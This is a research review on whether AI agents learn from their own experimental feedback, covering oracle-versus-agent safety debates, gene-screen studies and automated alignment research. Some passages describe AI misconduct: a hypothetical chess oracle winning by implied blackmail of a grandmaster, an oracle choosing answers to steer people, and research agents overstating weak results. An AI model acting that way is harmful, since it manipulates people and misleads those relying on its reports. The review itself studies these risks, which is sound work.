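One commenter objected that the argument proves too much. Its structure stays the same if we replace "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", which ordinary chess programs do safely. The argument seems much stronger if the task is "take over the galaxy". It therefore needs to explain which tasks are dangerous, and the essay doesn't show whether curing cancer is one of them. Another commenter suggested that the risk depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world.

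Chess programs are safe partly because they search only through legal moves. The commenter who proposed asking for another plan after each move also imagined an oracle that could use any means to win. It might tell the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, hinting that the player knew about an affair, so that the grandmaster would lose on purpose. This plan might be more reliable than good chess, but the oracle could find it only by considering ways to influence the grandmaster as well as chess moves.

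The plan-search argument also requires a system that can find an effective plan without feedback. If a plan has 40 steps, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of going as predicted, the whole plan works only 1.5 per cent of the time. For an even chance of success, the system would have to predict each step correctly 98.3 per cent of the time. Someone who could observe each result and correct the plan would need much less foresight.

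Yudkowsky meant systems far beyond human ability, which might predict well enough for long plans to work. A plan could also include instructions for correcting itself, as the search program does. The argument is weaker for a system that predicts the task no better than the aptamer tools did. Most of its plans would fail, whatever their purpose, until somebody reported the results back to it.

### Answers fixed by truth

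Other researchers believe that an oracle can be much safer than an agent if its training rewards only true answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The training objective would not depend on what happens when people use the answers. The system could check the actions of other AI systems, help people choose experiments, and assist with research on building safer AI.

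Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn this system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the suggested action, telling it what happened and repeating. This is closed-loop experimentation with an oracle, and it requires no change to the oracle itself.

In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic said it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. In the critic's example, an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. A defender of the proposal replied that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes in the world instead of the answers themselves, measures those outcomes over long periods and gives the system frequent feedback. The defender put a system trained for years to raise a company's share price, with many actions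 and observations every second, at one extreme and a system trained only on whether its answers are correct at the other. The critic agreed that this was a spectrum but thought that people could accidentally create an agent whenever an oracle's answers had consistent effects, even without feedback.

Another objection was that an oracle counts as an agent if people act on its advice in any way. The defender disagreed, because an agent's outputs depend on what people will do with them and an oracle's don't. Suppose recipe A is better than recipe B, and the questioner plans to run whichever recipe the system doesn't recommend. An oracle that gives true answers will still recommend A, and the questioner will run B. A system that chooses its answer to get the better recipe run will recommend B, because the questioner will then run A.

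The defender thought that connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could produce dangerous behaviour in the same way as long-term training on outcomes. Asking the oracle for a plan worried the defender much less. Another participant found this difference plausible but uncertain, and asked what would happen if people requested code for a robot and installed whatever the oracle wrote. Even an oracle trained only to be truthful might then push the world strongly in some direction.

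That question shows a gap in the defender's argument. Truth determines the answer to a question, but the question may ask for the result of a search. The true answer to "At what temperature does this metal melt?" involves no plan, but the true answer to "Which plan is most likely to cure cancer?" is the plan at the top of Wentworth's list. Perfect honesty would not make that plan safe, though an honest oracle could answer a second question about how likely the plan is to harm people, which would help with recognising harmful plans.

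The defender's view is right only if training produces a system whose answers depend only on truth. The critic doubted this for very capable systems. Several theories might explain the data equally well but imply different answers about matters that people cannot check, and the system could choose among them to influence what people do. The view also assumes that people won't ask for powerful plans and follow them without checking. Loops are the more worrying step only if they add a lot to what the system can achieve, which is more likely for aptamers than for a problem where the first answer usually works.

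Bengio has since proposed closing the loop deliberately. In Rob Wiblin's interview with him (2026), he said that an honest predictor can also control an agent. A user or program asks the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to meet a safety goal, then uses the answers to choose one. Bengio believed that such an agent could keep the predictor's safety guarantees, but he had not yet published the mathematics.

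The safety of this agent would depend on accurate predictions at every step. Suppose it accepts any action with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. If it takes 1,000 actions at that limit and the risks are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. For long tasks, it would need a much stricter limit on each action or a limit on the total risk. An oracle that writes the whole plan in advance needs only one estimate of harm, but that estimate has to cover all 1,000 actions and be made before anyone has seen any results.

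## Whether current models learn from their own experiments

A feedback loop helps an AI system only if the system uses the results. Steady progress doesn't prove that it does, because an agent that works through a list of promising genes will keep finding useful ones even if it never looks at a result. The aptamer experiment had no comparison group, so it couldn't rule this out.

### Hiding and shuffling the results

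Researchers can test whether an agent learns from its own experiments by letting it keep running them while hiding or shuffling the results. With hidden results, the agent sees only which experiments it has run, and with shuffled results, it sees real results attached to the wrong experiments. If the agent does just as well as it does with the correct results, it was working from its prior.

Suppose an agent tests 100 genes and five of them are hits, meaning that switching them off has the effect the researchers are looking for. If the results are hidden, the agent knows only that it has tested those 100 genes. If the results are shuffled, it sees five genes labelled as hits, but each real hit has only a 5 per cent chance of being among them.

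Shuffling preserves the length and layout of the prompt and the number of hits, so these can't explain a difference in performance. But false hits can mislead an agent and so make true results look more valuable than they are. Shuffling within each round also leaves some real information. An agent that spent a whole round on one family of genes could still learn from the number of hits whether that family was promising.

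### No benefit from true results

Several of these tests use genetic screens, in which researchers change the activity of many genes, usually by switching them off one at a time, and measure how cells respond. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses a language model to choose the genes. The model chooses a batch, receives the results in its prompt and chooses the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21 per cent better on average than Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiment.

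In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether this agent used its results. They ran it without its extra software tools on five screens, each covering more than 18,000 genes. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and they looked up the outcomes in existing data. In the comparison version, they shuffled both the measurements and the hit labels. The table shows their figures averaged over the five screens.

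| Model | Hits per screen with true results | Hits per screen with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three models did slightly better with shuffled results. But choosing 640 genes at random would find about 30 hits per screen, so Qwen did no better than chance and Llama did only a little better. It isn't surprising that models performing this close to chance failed to learn from their results.

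Claude's result is more informative because Claude clearly beat chance. If we treat the five screens as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its gain from true results is about −5 to +3 hits per screen. This rules out a large benefit but not a 5 per cent improvement.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the true results to two standard statistical methods, a Gaussian process and Linear UCB. Apart from these results, the methods had only the numbers that represented each gene inside Llama or Qwen. In a screen for genes that affect interleukin-2, an immune signal, the Gaussian process found about 148 hits, while the Llama agent found 39 and the Qwen agent 33. The results therefore contained useful information that the two language models failed to use.

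Neither statistical method reliably beat both agents, though. In a screen for another immune signal, interferon gamma, the Gaussian process found 23 hits, fewer than either agent. Linear UCB beat the Qwen agent on all five screens but the Llama agent on only three.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that current language models do not design experiments by learning from the results in their prompts. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but the strongest model in the table dates from 2024.

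### A large benefit with a newer model

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used data from Cell Painting, a technique that stains parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes so software can measure thousands of features in the images. The agent had to find genes that changed one feature when switched off. In each of ten rounds, it chose 100 genes from a list of about 8,000. The researchers repeated this ten-round process ten times for each of ten features.

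| Information given to the agent | Average hits, Sonnet 4.5 | Average hits, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results with more image details, and a running list of hypotheses | Not tested | 31.4 |

Random selection found 11 hits. Sonnet 4.6 found nearly twice as many using only its prior knowledge. Giving it the true results added about nine more hits, a 44 per cent gain that disappeared when Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the labels.

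The agent gained by following up its successes. After finding one hit in a group of proteins that work together, it tested the other members of the group. In one run where the agent was not shown its results, it happened to reach a promising group in round 7 and found six hits. It found only two in the next round because it could not tell that it should continue.

Background knowledge is essential here because the results contain little information. If about 3 per cent of the tested genes are hits, the labels from each round of 100 genes provide at most 19 bits, or about 190 bits over ten rounds, but specifying all 152 hits for one of the features takes about 1,080 bits. An agent can make up some of the difference if it knows which genes work together, because each hit then makes several untested genes more likely to be hits.

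The benefit varied widely between features. True results raised the average from 17 hits to 43 for one feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 for another. Richer feedback added only about two hits on average. It let the agent notice, for example, that genes from several unrelated groups changed the images in the same way, apparently because they all stopped cells from dividing. But the list contained few additional genes that the agent could find only by this kind of reasoning.

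The agent also had help finding the pattern, from a program and from its instructions. Related genes often have names that start with the same letters, so the program counted the most common beginnings among the hits and added them to the prompt. The agent also had instructions to look for untested genes with similar names. The shuffled version had the same kind of prompt, so the gain did depend on true results.

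### Why the older model gained so little

Judging by the averages, Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from true results. (The paper gives the gain as 0.8 in some places, and neither figure is statistically significant.) One reason is that 45 per cent of the genes it proposed when it had results were not on the list, compared with 9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's unlisted genes were usually real and from the right families, but the data didn't include them, so the researchers' program replaced them with random genes.

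Sonnet 4.5 kept to the list in the first round. But from about the sixth round onwards, when it had the most results to learn from, roughly 60 per cent of its proposals were mistakenly for items not on the list.

A rough calculation suggests that these lost places explain much of the difference between the models. About 450 of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 tests went to random genes, which would have produced about five of its 21.8 hits. The other 550 tests produced about 17 hits, a success rate of about 3 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 had a similar success rate for the genes it chose itself, but it chose more than 900 of them. That rate is harder to sustain over more tests because the easiest hits tend to come first, so Sonnet 4.5 may still have been worse at using results, but at least part of its problem was failing to follow instructions.

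An agent can therefore draw sensible conclusions from its results and still fail the shuffling test, because it may be unable to turn those conclusions into valid experiments. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model may also know more biology and reason better, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

### A small benefit across five models

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues at the drug company Genentech then tested a wider range of models in *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026). They collected 1,389 genetic screens that used CRISPR, a tool for changing the activity of chosen genes, and kept 1,349 for training, 20 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. In each test screen, a system chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, about 5 per cent of the genes in the screen.

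For the comparison without results, Edwards and colleagues hid the hit labels rather than shuffling them. The models still saw which genes they had already chosen. The score is the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random selection, with a penalty for invented genes and unfilled places.

| Model | Score with labels | Score without labels | Drop without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
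| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did worse without labels, which suggests that they used the results. But they kept between 88 and 93 per cent of their scores, so most of their success came from what they already knew. Gemini did better without any results than Kimi, Qwen, GLM or Opus did with them.

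The choice of test screens may have made prior knowledge look more important than it usually is. Edwards and colleagues included only screens where the best language model in an earlier study could already predict some of the hits. If no model had useful prior knowledge of a screen, feedback might contribute a larger share of the hits, though a model that didn't understand the biology might also learn less from each hit.

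Like Sonnet 4.5, all five models chose a larger share of their genes from outside the screen when the labels were visible. The share rose from 37 to 54 per cent for Kimi and from 29 to 35 per cent for Opus. The labels may therefore have improved the models' valid choices by more than the scores suggest.

### Training a model to use feedback

Edwards and colleagues also trained a small neural network, AssayFormer, to choose genes based on earlier results. They first trained it on past screens to predict which untested genes would be hits, then trained it on complete ten-round searches. In these searches, they rewarded it only for hits beyond those found by a frozen copy that didn't receive the results.

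AssayFormer scored 4.83. The best language model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same with labels (4.81). Rewarding the network for its overall score at the end of the search, instead of for its advantage over the copy, lowered its score to 4.29.

One screen shows how much the labels could change AssayFormer's choices. The task was to find genes that control an inflammatory response in human cells, and the screen contained 169 hits. After three rounds, AssayFormer had tested 300 genes and found 24 hits. Its fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits from nine broad biological categories. Without the labels from the earlier rounds, that batch would have contained 7 hits from four categories. A random batch would contain about one hit. This is a single example chosen for illustration, and AssayFormer is not a language model.

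Language models tended to start well and then level off, while AssayFormer started slowly and improved as results came in. Letting a language model choose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven raised the score to 5.67 and found almost 28 per cent of all hits, whether the language model was Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol.

AssayFormer's skill at using feedback also came from earlier feedback, because it had learned from past screens which hits tend to occur together. Its performance more than doubled as Edwards and colleagues increased the number of training screens from one to 1,349, with no clear sign of levelling off. Making the network larger helped little.

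Training on these screens also raised the score of a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.65 to 3.69. But Edwards and colleagues report scores without labels only for the original Qwen model, so it is unclear whether the trained version became better at using feedback or just learned which genes are likely to be hits.

### A changed proposal and a better one

Another way to test an agent is to alter its results and see whether it makes a different choice. *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model chose settings for retraining neural networks that predict how physical systems, such as a wave moving along a line, change over time. It could try 20 configurations of 12 settings, including the learning rate.

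The model already had a strong prior. Its first configuration, chosen before it had seen any score, typically beat 91.7 per cent of random configurations. Random search would need eight trials for an even chance of doing as well. By Yudkowsky's formula, the first configuration represents about 3.6 bits of optimization power relative to a random draw.

After 20 trials, the model had beaten random search in all 36 runs and a standard Bayesian optimizer in 35. But these results don't show that it learned from the scores. A model with a good prior could make 20 good guesses without using the scores and still end up with an excellent configuration, because the experimenters keep the best one.

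Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore went back to points in 18 of the runs, reassigned the earlier scores among the configurations, and asked the model for its next proposal. They measured how much this proposal differed from the original. Because the model may give different answers to identical prompts, they compared this difference with the effect of changing only the scores' format, for example from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2.

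In all 18 runs, reassigning the scores among the configurations shifted the model's proposals more than rewriting the scores did. The extra shift was typically about as large as changing one of the four settings that the model picked from a short list. Rewriting the scores had no measurable effect, even though it changed more characters in the prompt. The model was therefore responding to which configuration had received which score.

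This shows that the results influenced the next choice, but not that they improved it. Chan and Mora Jimenez never retrained the networks with the new proposals, so they could not compare the proposals' quality. They say the response might not be rational or improve performance.

Feedback can make a model's choice worse. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small language models became more likely to repeat an instruction to a software tool after seeing it fail. None of the models' most likely answers matched the failing instruction before the attempt, but 19 per cent repeated it exactly afterwards.

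Most of this effect came from having the failed instruction in the prompt, and it also occurred when the models saw a neutral message instead of the error. In a code-repair task, however, the error message itself pushed the models slightly away from the failed program. Because the list of past experiments can by itself change what a model does next, there is good reason to keep it in the prompt when hiding the results.

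To find out whether feedback improves an agent's choices, researchers have to run the full search with true results and with altered ones, then compare what each search finds. *FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison, but the result was inconclusive. Its system uses GPT-4o mini, an older and relatively small model, to write hypotheses such as "reducing this ingredient will help" and revise them after each experiment. The main tasks were to improve laboratory procedures and growth media for cells, using existing data.

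When Chen and colleagues shuffled the feedback used to revise the hypotheses, the average final result got worse, but the average best result found along the way improved. Neither difference was statistically significant. They shuffled only this feedback, not the experimental history used for predictions, so the test couldn't show whether the system as a whole learned from its experiments.

### Comparisons with Bayesian optimization

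The hidden-result tests show that a language model can beat Bayesian optimization without seeing any experimental results. Beating it therefore doesn't show that a model is good at learning from experiments, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. In Wainrib and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 hits without seeing any results, while a Bayesian optimizer that saw all of them found 19.5. In the Genentech study, Gemini scored 4.38 without labels, while an optimizer designed for genetic screens scored 2.59 with them.

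An optimizer with little built-in knowledge of biology has to use many of its trials to learn what a language model already learned from text. The two can reach similar scores, the optimizer by learning from its results and the language model by relying on prior knowledge. Their ranking also depends on the number of trials, because a lead from prior knowledge can shrink as an optimizer collects more results. In several of Chan and Mora Jimenez's runs, the Bayesian optimizer was still improving after 20 trials.

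The quality of the optimizer matters too. Wainrib and colleagues chose theirs to be a conservative comparison and acknowledge that better information about the genes could have improved it. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the same Gaussian process did nearly four times as well as the Llama agent on one screen and about half as well on another.

### Why the studies disagree

Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement between Gupta and colleagues and Wainrib and colleagues. The best evidence is that when Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 were given the same task and prompts, only Sonnet 4.6 gained clearly from true results, partly because it kept to the list of available genes. Gupta and colleagues tested models older than either of these.

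Feedback increased the number of hits for Sonnet 4.6 by 44 per cent but raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and generally stronger model, by only about 9 per cent. Model strength does not explain this difference. In the Genentech study, feedback added about 0.3 points for all five models, although their scores ranged from 2.65 to 4.71.

Both figures come from comparisons with hidden results, so the choice between hiding and shuffling doesn't explain this gap either. Compared with shuffled results, Sonnet's gain would have looked larger, at 59 per cent, because the false labels reduced its hits by two.

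Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. In the Cell Painting data, genes from the same group often changed the same image feature, so one hit helped predict others. The Genentech screens covered many kinds of cell behaviour, where the pattern may have been harder to see. But there was a pattern to find, since AssayFormer gained substantially more from the labels than the language models did. AssayFormer had the advantage of having learned how to interpret such labels from 1,349 earlier screens.

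The instructions also differed. Wainrib and colleagues told their agent to follow up hits, pointed out common gene names and gave a measure of the strength of the evidence for each gene. Edwards and colleagues gave only hit or non-hit labels and told the models to use only their knowledge of biology. A model that took this literally would rely on its prior. Better instructions might therefore have increased the benefit of feedback without changing the model.

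Edwards and colleagues tested the hypothesis-keeping agent from the Cell Painting study on their own screens. It scored 2.76, well below Gemini or Opus with a simple prompt. This makes it less likely that instructions are the whole explanation, although the lower score may also be due to the model used to run the agent.

The most useful missing result is Sonnet 4.6's score without labels in the Genentech screens. Edwards and colleagues reported only its score with labels, which was 3.06. A large drop without labels would suggest that Sonnet 4.6 is unusually good at using feedback, while a small drop would point to the task or the instructions. Running each study's prompt on the other's data would help separate the effects of the task from those of the instructions.

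The Genentech result and Gupta and colleagues' result conflict much less than they first appear to. A five-screen test that cannot rule out a 5 per cent benefit can barely distinguish the 7 to 12 per cent drops in the Genentech study from no effect. The older models may have used feedback slightly or not at all.

None of these studies shows how well the models would learn from new, noisy laboratory measurements. All the genetic studies looked up recorded results and treated them as correct. If 3 per cent of the genes an agent tests are real hits, and the experiment wrongly reports 3 per cent of the others as hits, about half of the reported hits will be false. In the Cell Painting study, shuffled labels led the agent to pursue the wrong gene families and reduced its average on the most difficult feature from 12.8 hits to 7.6. On such a task, an agent that trusted noisy results could do worse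 than one that never saw them.

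## What iteration adds in automated research

A machine-learning experiment can take as little as half an hour, so an AI agent that studies other models can complete dozens of rounds in two days. Its best result usually improves over those rounds. This may be because the agent uses feedback, or because the best of 150 attempts tends to be better than the best of five, even if the agent never looks at a score.

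### One round, step by step

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, one at a time, with five agents on each. One fault was deception, in which the target model, Gemma-2-2B, could state a fact correctly when asked plainly and then deny it when the user applied pressure.

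Before the rounds begin, four other agents write a survey of published methods. Each research agent then repeats these steps for up to 48 hours:

| Step | What happens | New information about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent reads the survey, its own notes and the other agents' results, then picks a method | The other agents' latest scores |
| Write-up | It describes the method and the reasons for it, and cannot change this later | None |
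| Code | It writes the training program, and a monitoring model checks that the program follows the rules | None |
| Run | The program trains the target model for about 30 minutes | None until testing |
| Reading of results | A separate program tests the trained model and returns the scores | The agent's own scores |
| Next choice | The agent posts the result, updates its notes and starts again | None |

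The best deception method began with the hypothesis that the model knew the truth and that pressure changed only what it reported. The agent used pairs of training prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true or false, so the model could learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user wrote.

The agent sees one score for each benchmark, or standard test, but never the test questions. The benchmarks average about 200 examples each. If every example is marked right or wrong, a score on 200 examples can take 201 values and carries at most 7.7 bits. A round with four benchmarks therefore returns at most about 31 bits, plus a pass/fail verdict on whether the training damaged the model's general abilities.

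### Ten faults and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues measure progress by how far a method moves the model from its original score towards a perfect one:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so closing 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on another counts as 30 per cent. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

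| Fault | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a text) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
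| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% |

Five agents shared the work, and each completed roughly 9 to 44 rounds per fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark hidden from the agents.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

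On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. This compares the best of more than 150 attempts with the average of six. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best human proposal closed around 60 to 70 per cent of the gap.

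The human ideas show one weakness of a single answer, which is that it can't be revised after a test. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. One test would have revealed either problem, and a small change might have fixed it. But the comparison can't show how much testing and revising would have helped, because the agents also had far more attempts. Chen and colleagues add that the best of about 150 noisy scores is partly luck.

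Starting from a human idea made little difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. In a test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the added variety disappeared after about 20 attempts.

### Feedback or more attempts

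On average, the agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Agents that ignored every score could produce the same pattern, so it need not reflect fast learning followed by diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on no improvement. The best of 150 draws is then 2.65 standard deviations above the centre on average, and the best of the first 37 is 2.13, by the approximation used earlier for imagined recipes. The first quarter of the attempts therefore brings about 80 per cent of the gain without any learning.

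Changes in the agents' proposals are better evidence of learning. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. More often, they kept to the method favoured in the literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique.

Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy task with parts of the system removed. Without the shared forum and leaderboard, each agent saw only its own results, and the best of 150 methods closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3 per cent. But this comparison ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points. Unlike the tests on genetic screens, none of the versions hid an agent's own scores from it.

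*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that a similar agent for correcting safety faults outperformed methods that did not adapt. This suggests that feedback helps, but such a comparison isolates the effect of feedback only if the agent and the other methods get the same budget.

The later attempts may also matter less than their scores suggest. Chen and colleagues checked some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model plays a difficult user and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (lower is better). For deception, the untrained model's rating was 7.5. A method near the middle of the agents' ranking lowered it to 5.4 and the winning method to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a middling method and to 2.1 with the winner. They checked only four methods for each fault, so they could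 have missed a small benefit from the later attempts.

How long iteration keeps improving the score varies by task. In two further experiments, 12 agents spent a week correcting ten faults at once in a larger model. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after a day and 21.6 on the last day. With a 72-billion-parameter model, it rose from 4.2 after two hours to 38.7 on the third day, and none of the next 112 attempts scored higher.

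### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

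Both models worked in a loop, so the test compares the two models, not a loop with a single answer. Mythos Preview may have written much faster code on its first attempt, made better use of each timing, or both. Giving each model one attempt without timings would show how much of the 52-fold speed-up depended on feedback. Anthropic also warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that real training would not speed up by the same amount.

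Anthropic separately tested one part of the loop, choosing the next step. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

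### The same budget with and without a loop

Revising an answer takes more compute than writing it once, so an improvement doesn't prove that revision was a good use of the extra compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) illustrates this with Self-Refine, a method in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. Three rounds of criticism take seven calls to the model, so a fair comparison is to make seven independent attempts and return the most common answer. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, independent attempts beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion, a related method in which a model reflects on its earlier attempts.

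In Self-Refine, the same model writes and criticizes the answer, so the loop includes no experiment and adds no new information about the world.

Even when a coding agent can test its programs, revising them may work less well than making several independent attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared independent attempts with SWE-agent, a coding agent that revises its work, on competitive-programming problems. At the same cost, independent attempts did better across models and levels of difficulty. The agent often spent much of its budget on unproductive revisions, while the independent attempts covered a wider range of ideas. These problems are self-contained, so a model has most of the information it needs before it starts. The study covers only one agent, and its conclusions don't extend to ordinary software engineering.

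Database queries gave the opposite result. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), a model translates questions into Cypher, a database query language, and corrects its queries after seeing what the database returns. The table shows GLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Up to three independent attempts | 0.373 | 0.467 |
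| Corrections based on database results | 0.438 | 0.542 |

The loop clearly beat independent attempts on the same budget, but its gain over one attempt was only 3 to 5 per cent. The independent attempts may have done badly because the model sampled them more randomly, or because the system kept the first one that returned any result. A better way of choosing among them might have changed the outcome, but it would have had to check the answers, which is a large part of what the loop does.

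The check doesn't always require running anything. *RubricRefine* (2026) compares a program with written criteria before running it. One revision guided by these criteria raised the success rate more than making four extra independent attempts and using the same criteria to pick the best.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI systems for programming, finds that the first one to three rounds of revision usually bring the largest gains. After that, progress levels off or reverses, because some of the feedback is noisy or misleading.

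A plausible reading of these mixed results is that independent attempts work well when the model already knows enough to solve the problem sometimes and a test can identify the successes. A loop helps more when the feedback contains something the model could not have guessed, such as the contents of a particular database.

### Sharing results between loops

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran 100 agents for 12 hours each and compared having them work alone with having them work in ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes through a forum. In both arrangements, every agent could test its own work repeatedly. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics processors, designing machine-learning methods and turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

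With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, the best of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 27 per cent, but more than half of that came from the proof task, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The median gain was 13 per cent.

A formula like the one for imagined recipes explains how ten teams can beat 100 agents:

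expected best score = average + standard deviation × (expected highest value among *n* draws from a bell curve)

On the machine-learning task Graph Node Classification, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores are normally distributed, the expected highest score is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 1.54 for ten. The expected best score is therefore 81.7 for 100 agents and 92.1 for ten teams, a 13 per cent advantage for the teams. The measured advantage was 17 per cent.

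Wang and colleagues found that a single team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they compared the two. They point out that one large team gives only one result, so there is nothing to choose from. Large groups also tend to settle on one approach.

Since the computing budget was the same, the teams' advantage must have come from sharing. But the notes could contain ideas as well as results, so the advantage doesn't measure feedback alone.

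Running the same loop for longer added very little. On Graph Node Classification, agents working alone averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Having two agents share notes for six hours used as much agent time as running one agent for 12, and sharing notes raised the average by 5.4 points.

### Research without a score

A program can score every attempt at the tasks above. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and a separate allowance for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

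The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this bias to explain the result.

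A lack of feedback doesn't explain it either. The agents' early ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets they had put together or generated themselves, rejected the ideas, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. A badly designed experiment can therefore cause a closed-loop system to abandon a good first answer.

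Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although each finished with more than half its model budget unspent. Dozens of AI reviews of their drafts identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

Part of the difficulty is that criticism of a research design gives an agent less guidance than a score does. With scores, an agent can compare two methods, keep the better one and vary it. If a reviewer calls a dataset unconvincing, the agent still has to work out what a convincing one would be.

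Better records of earlier experiments may help. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records what each experiment found, when the finding applies and what it implies for later choices. Before running a full experiment, the agent checks whether these records already show that the idea is worth pursuing. If they don't, it runs a small pilot that tests only the open question.

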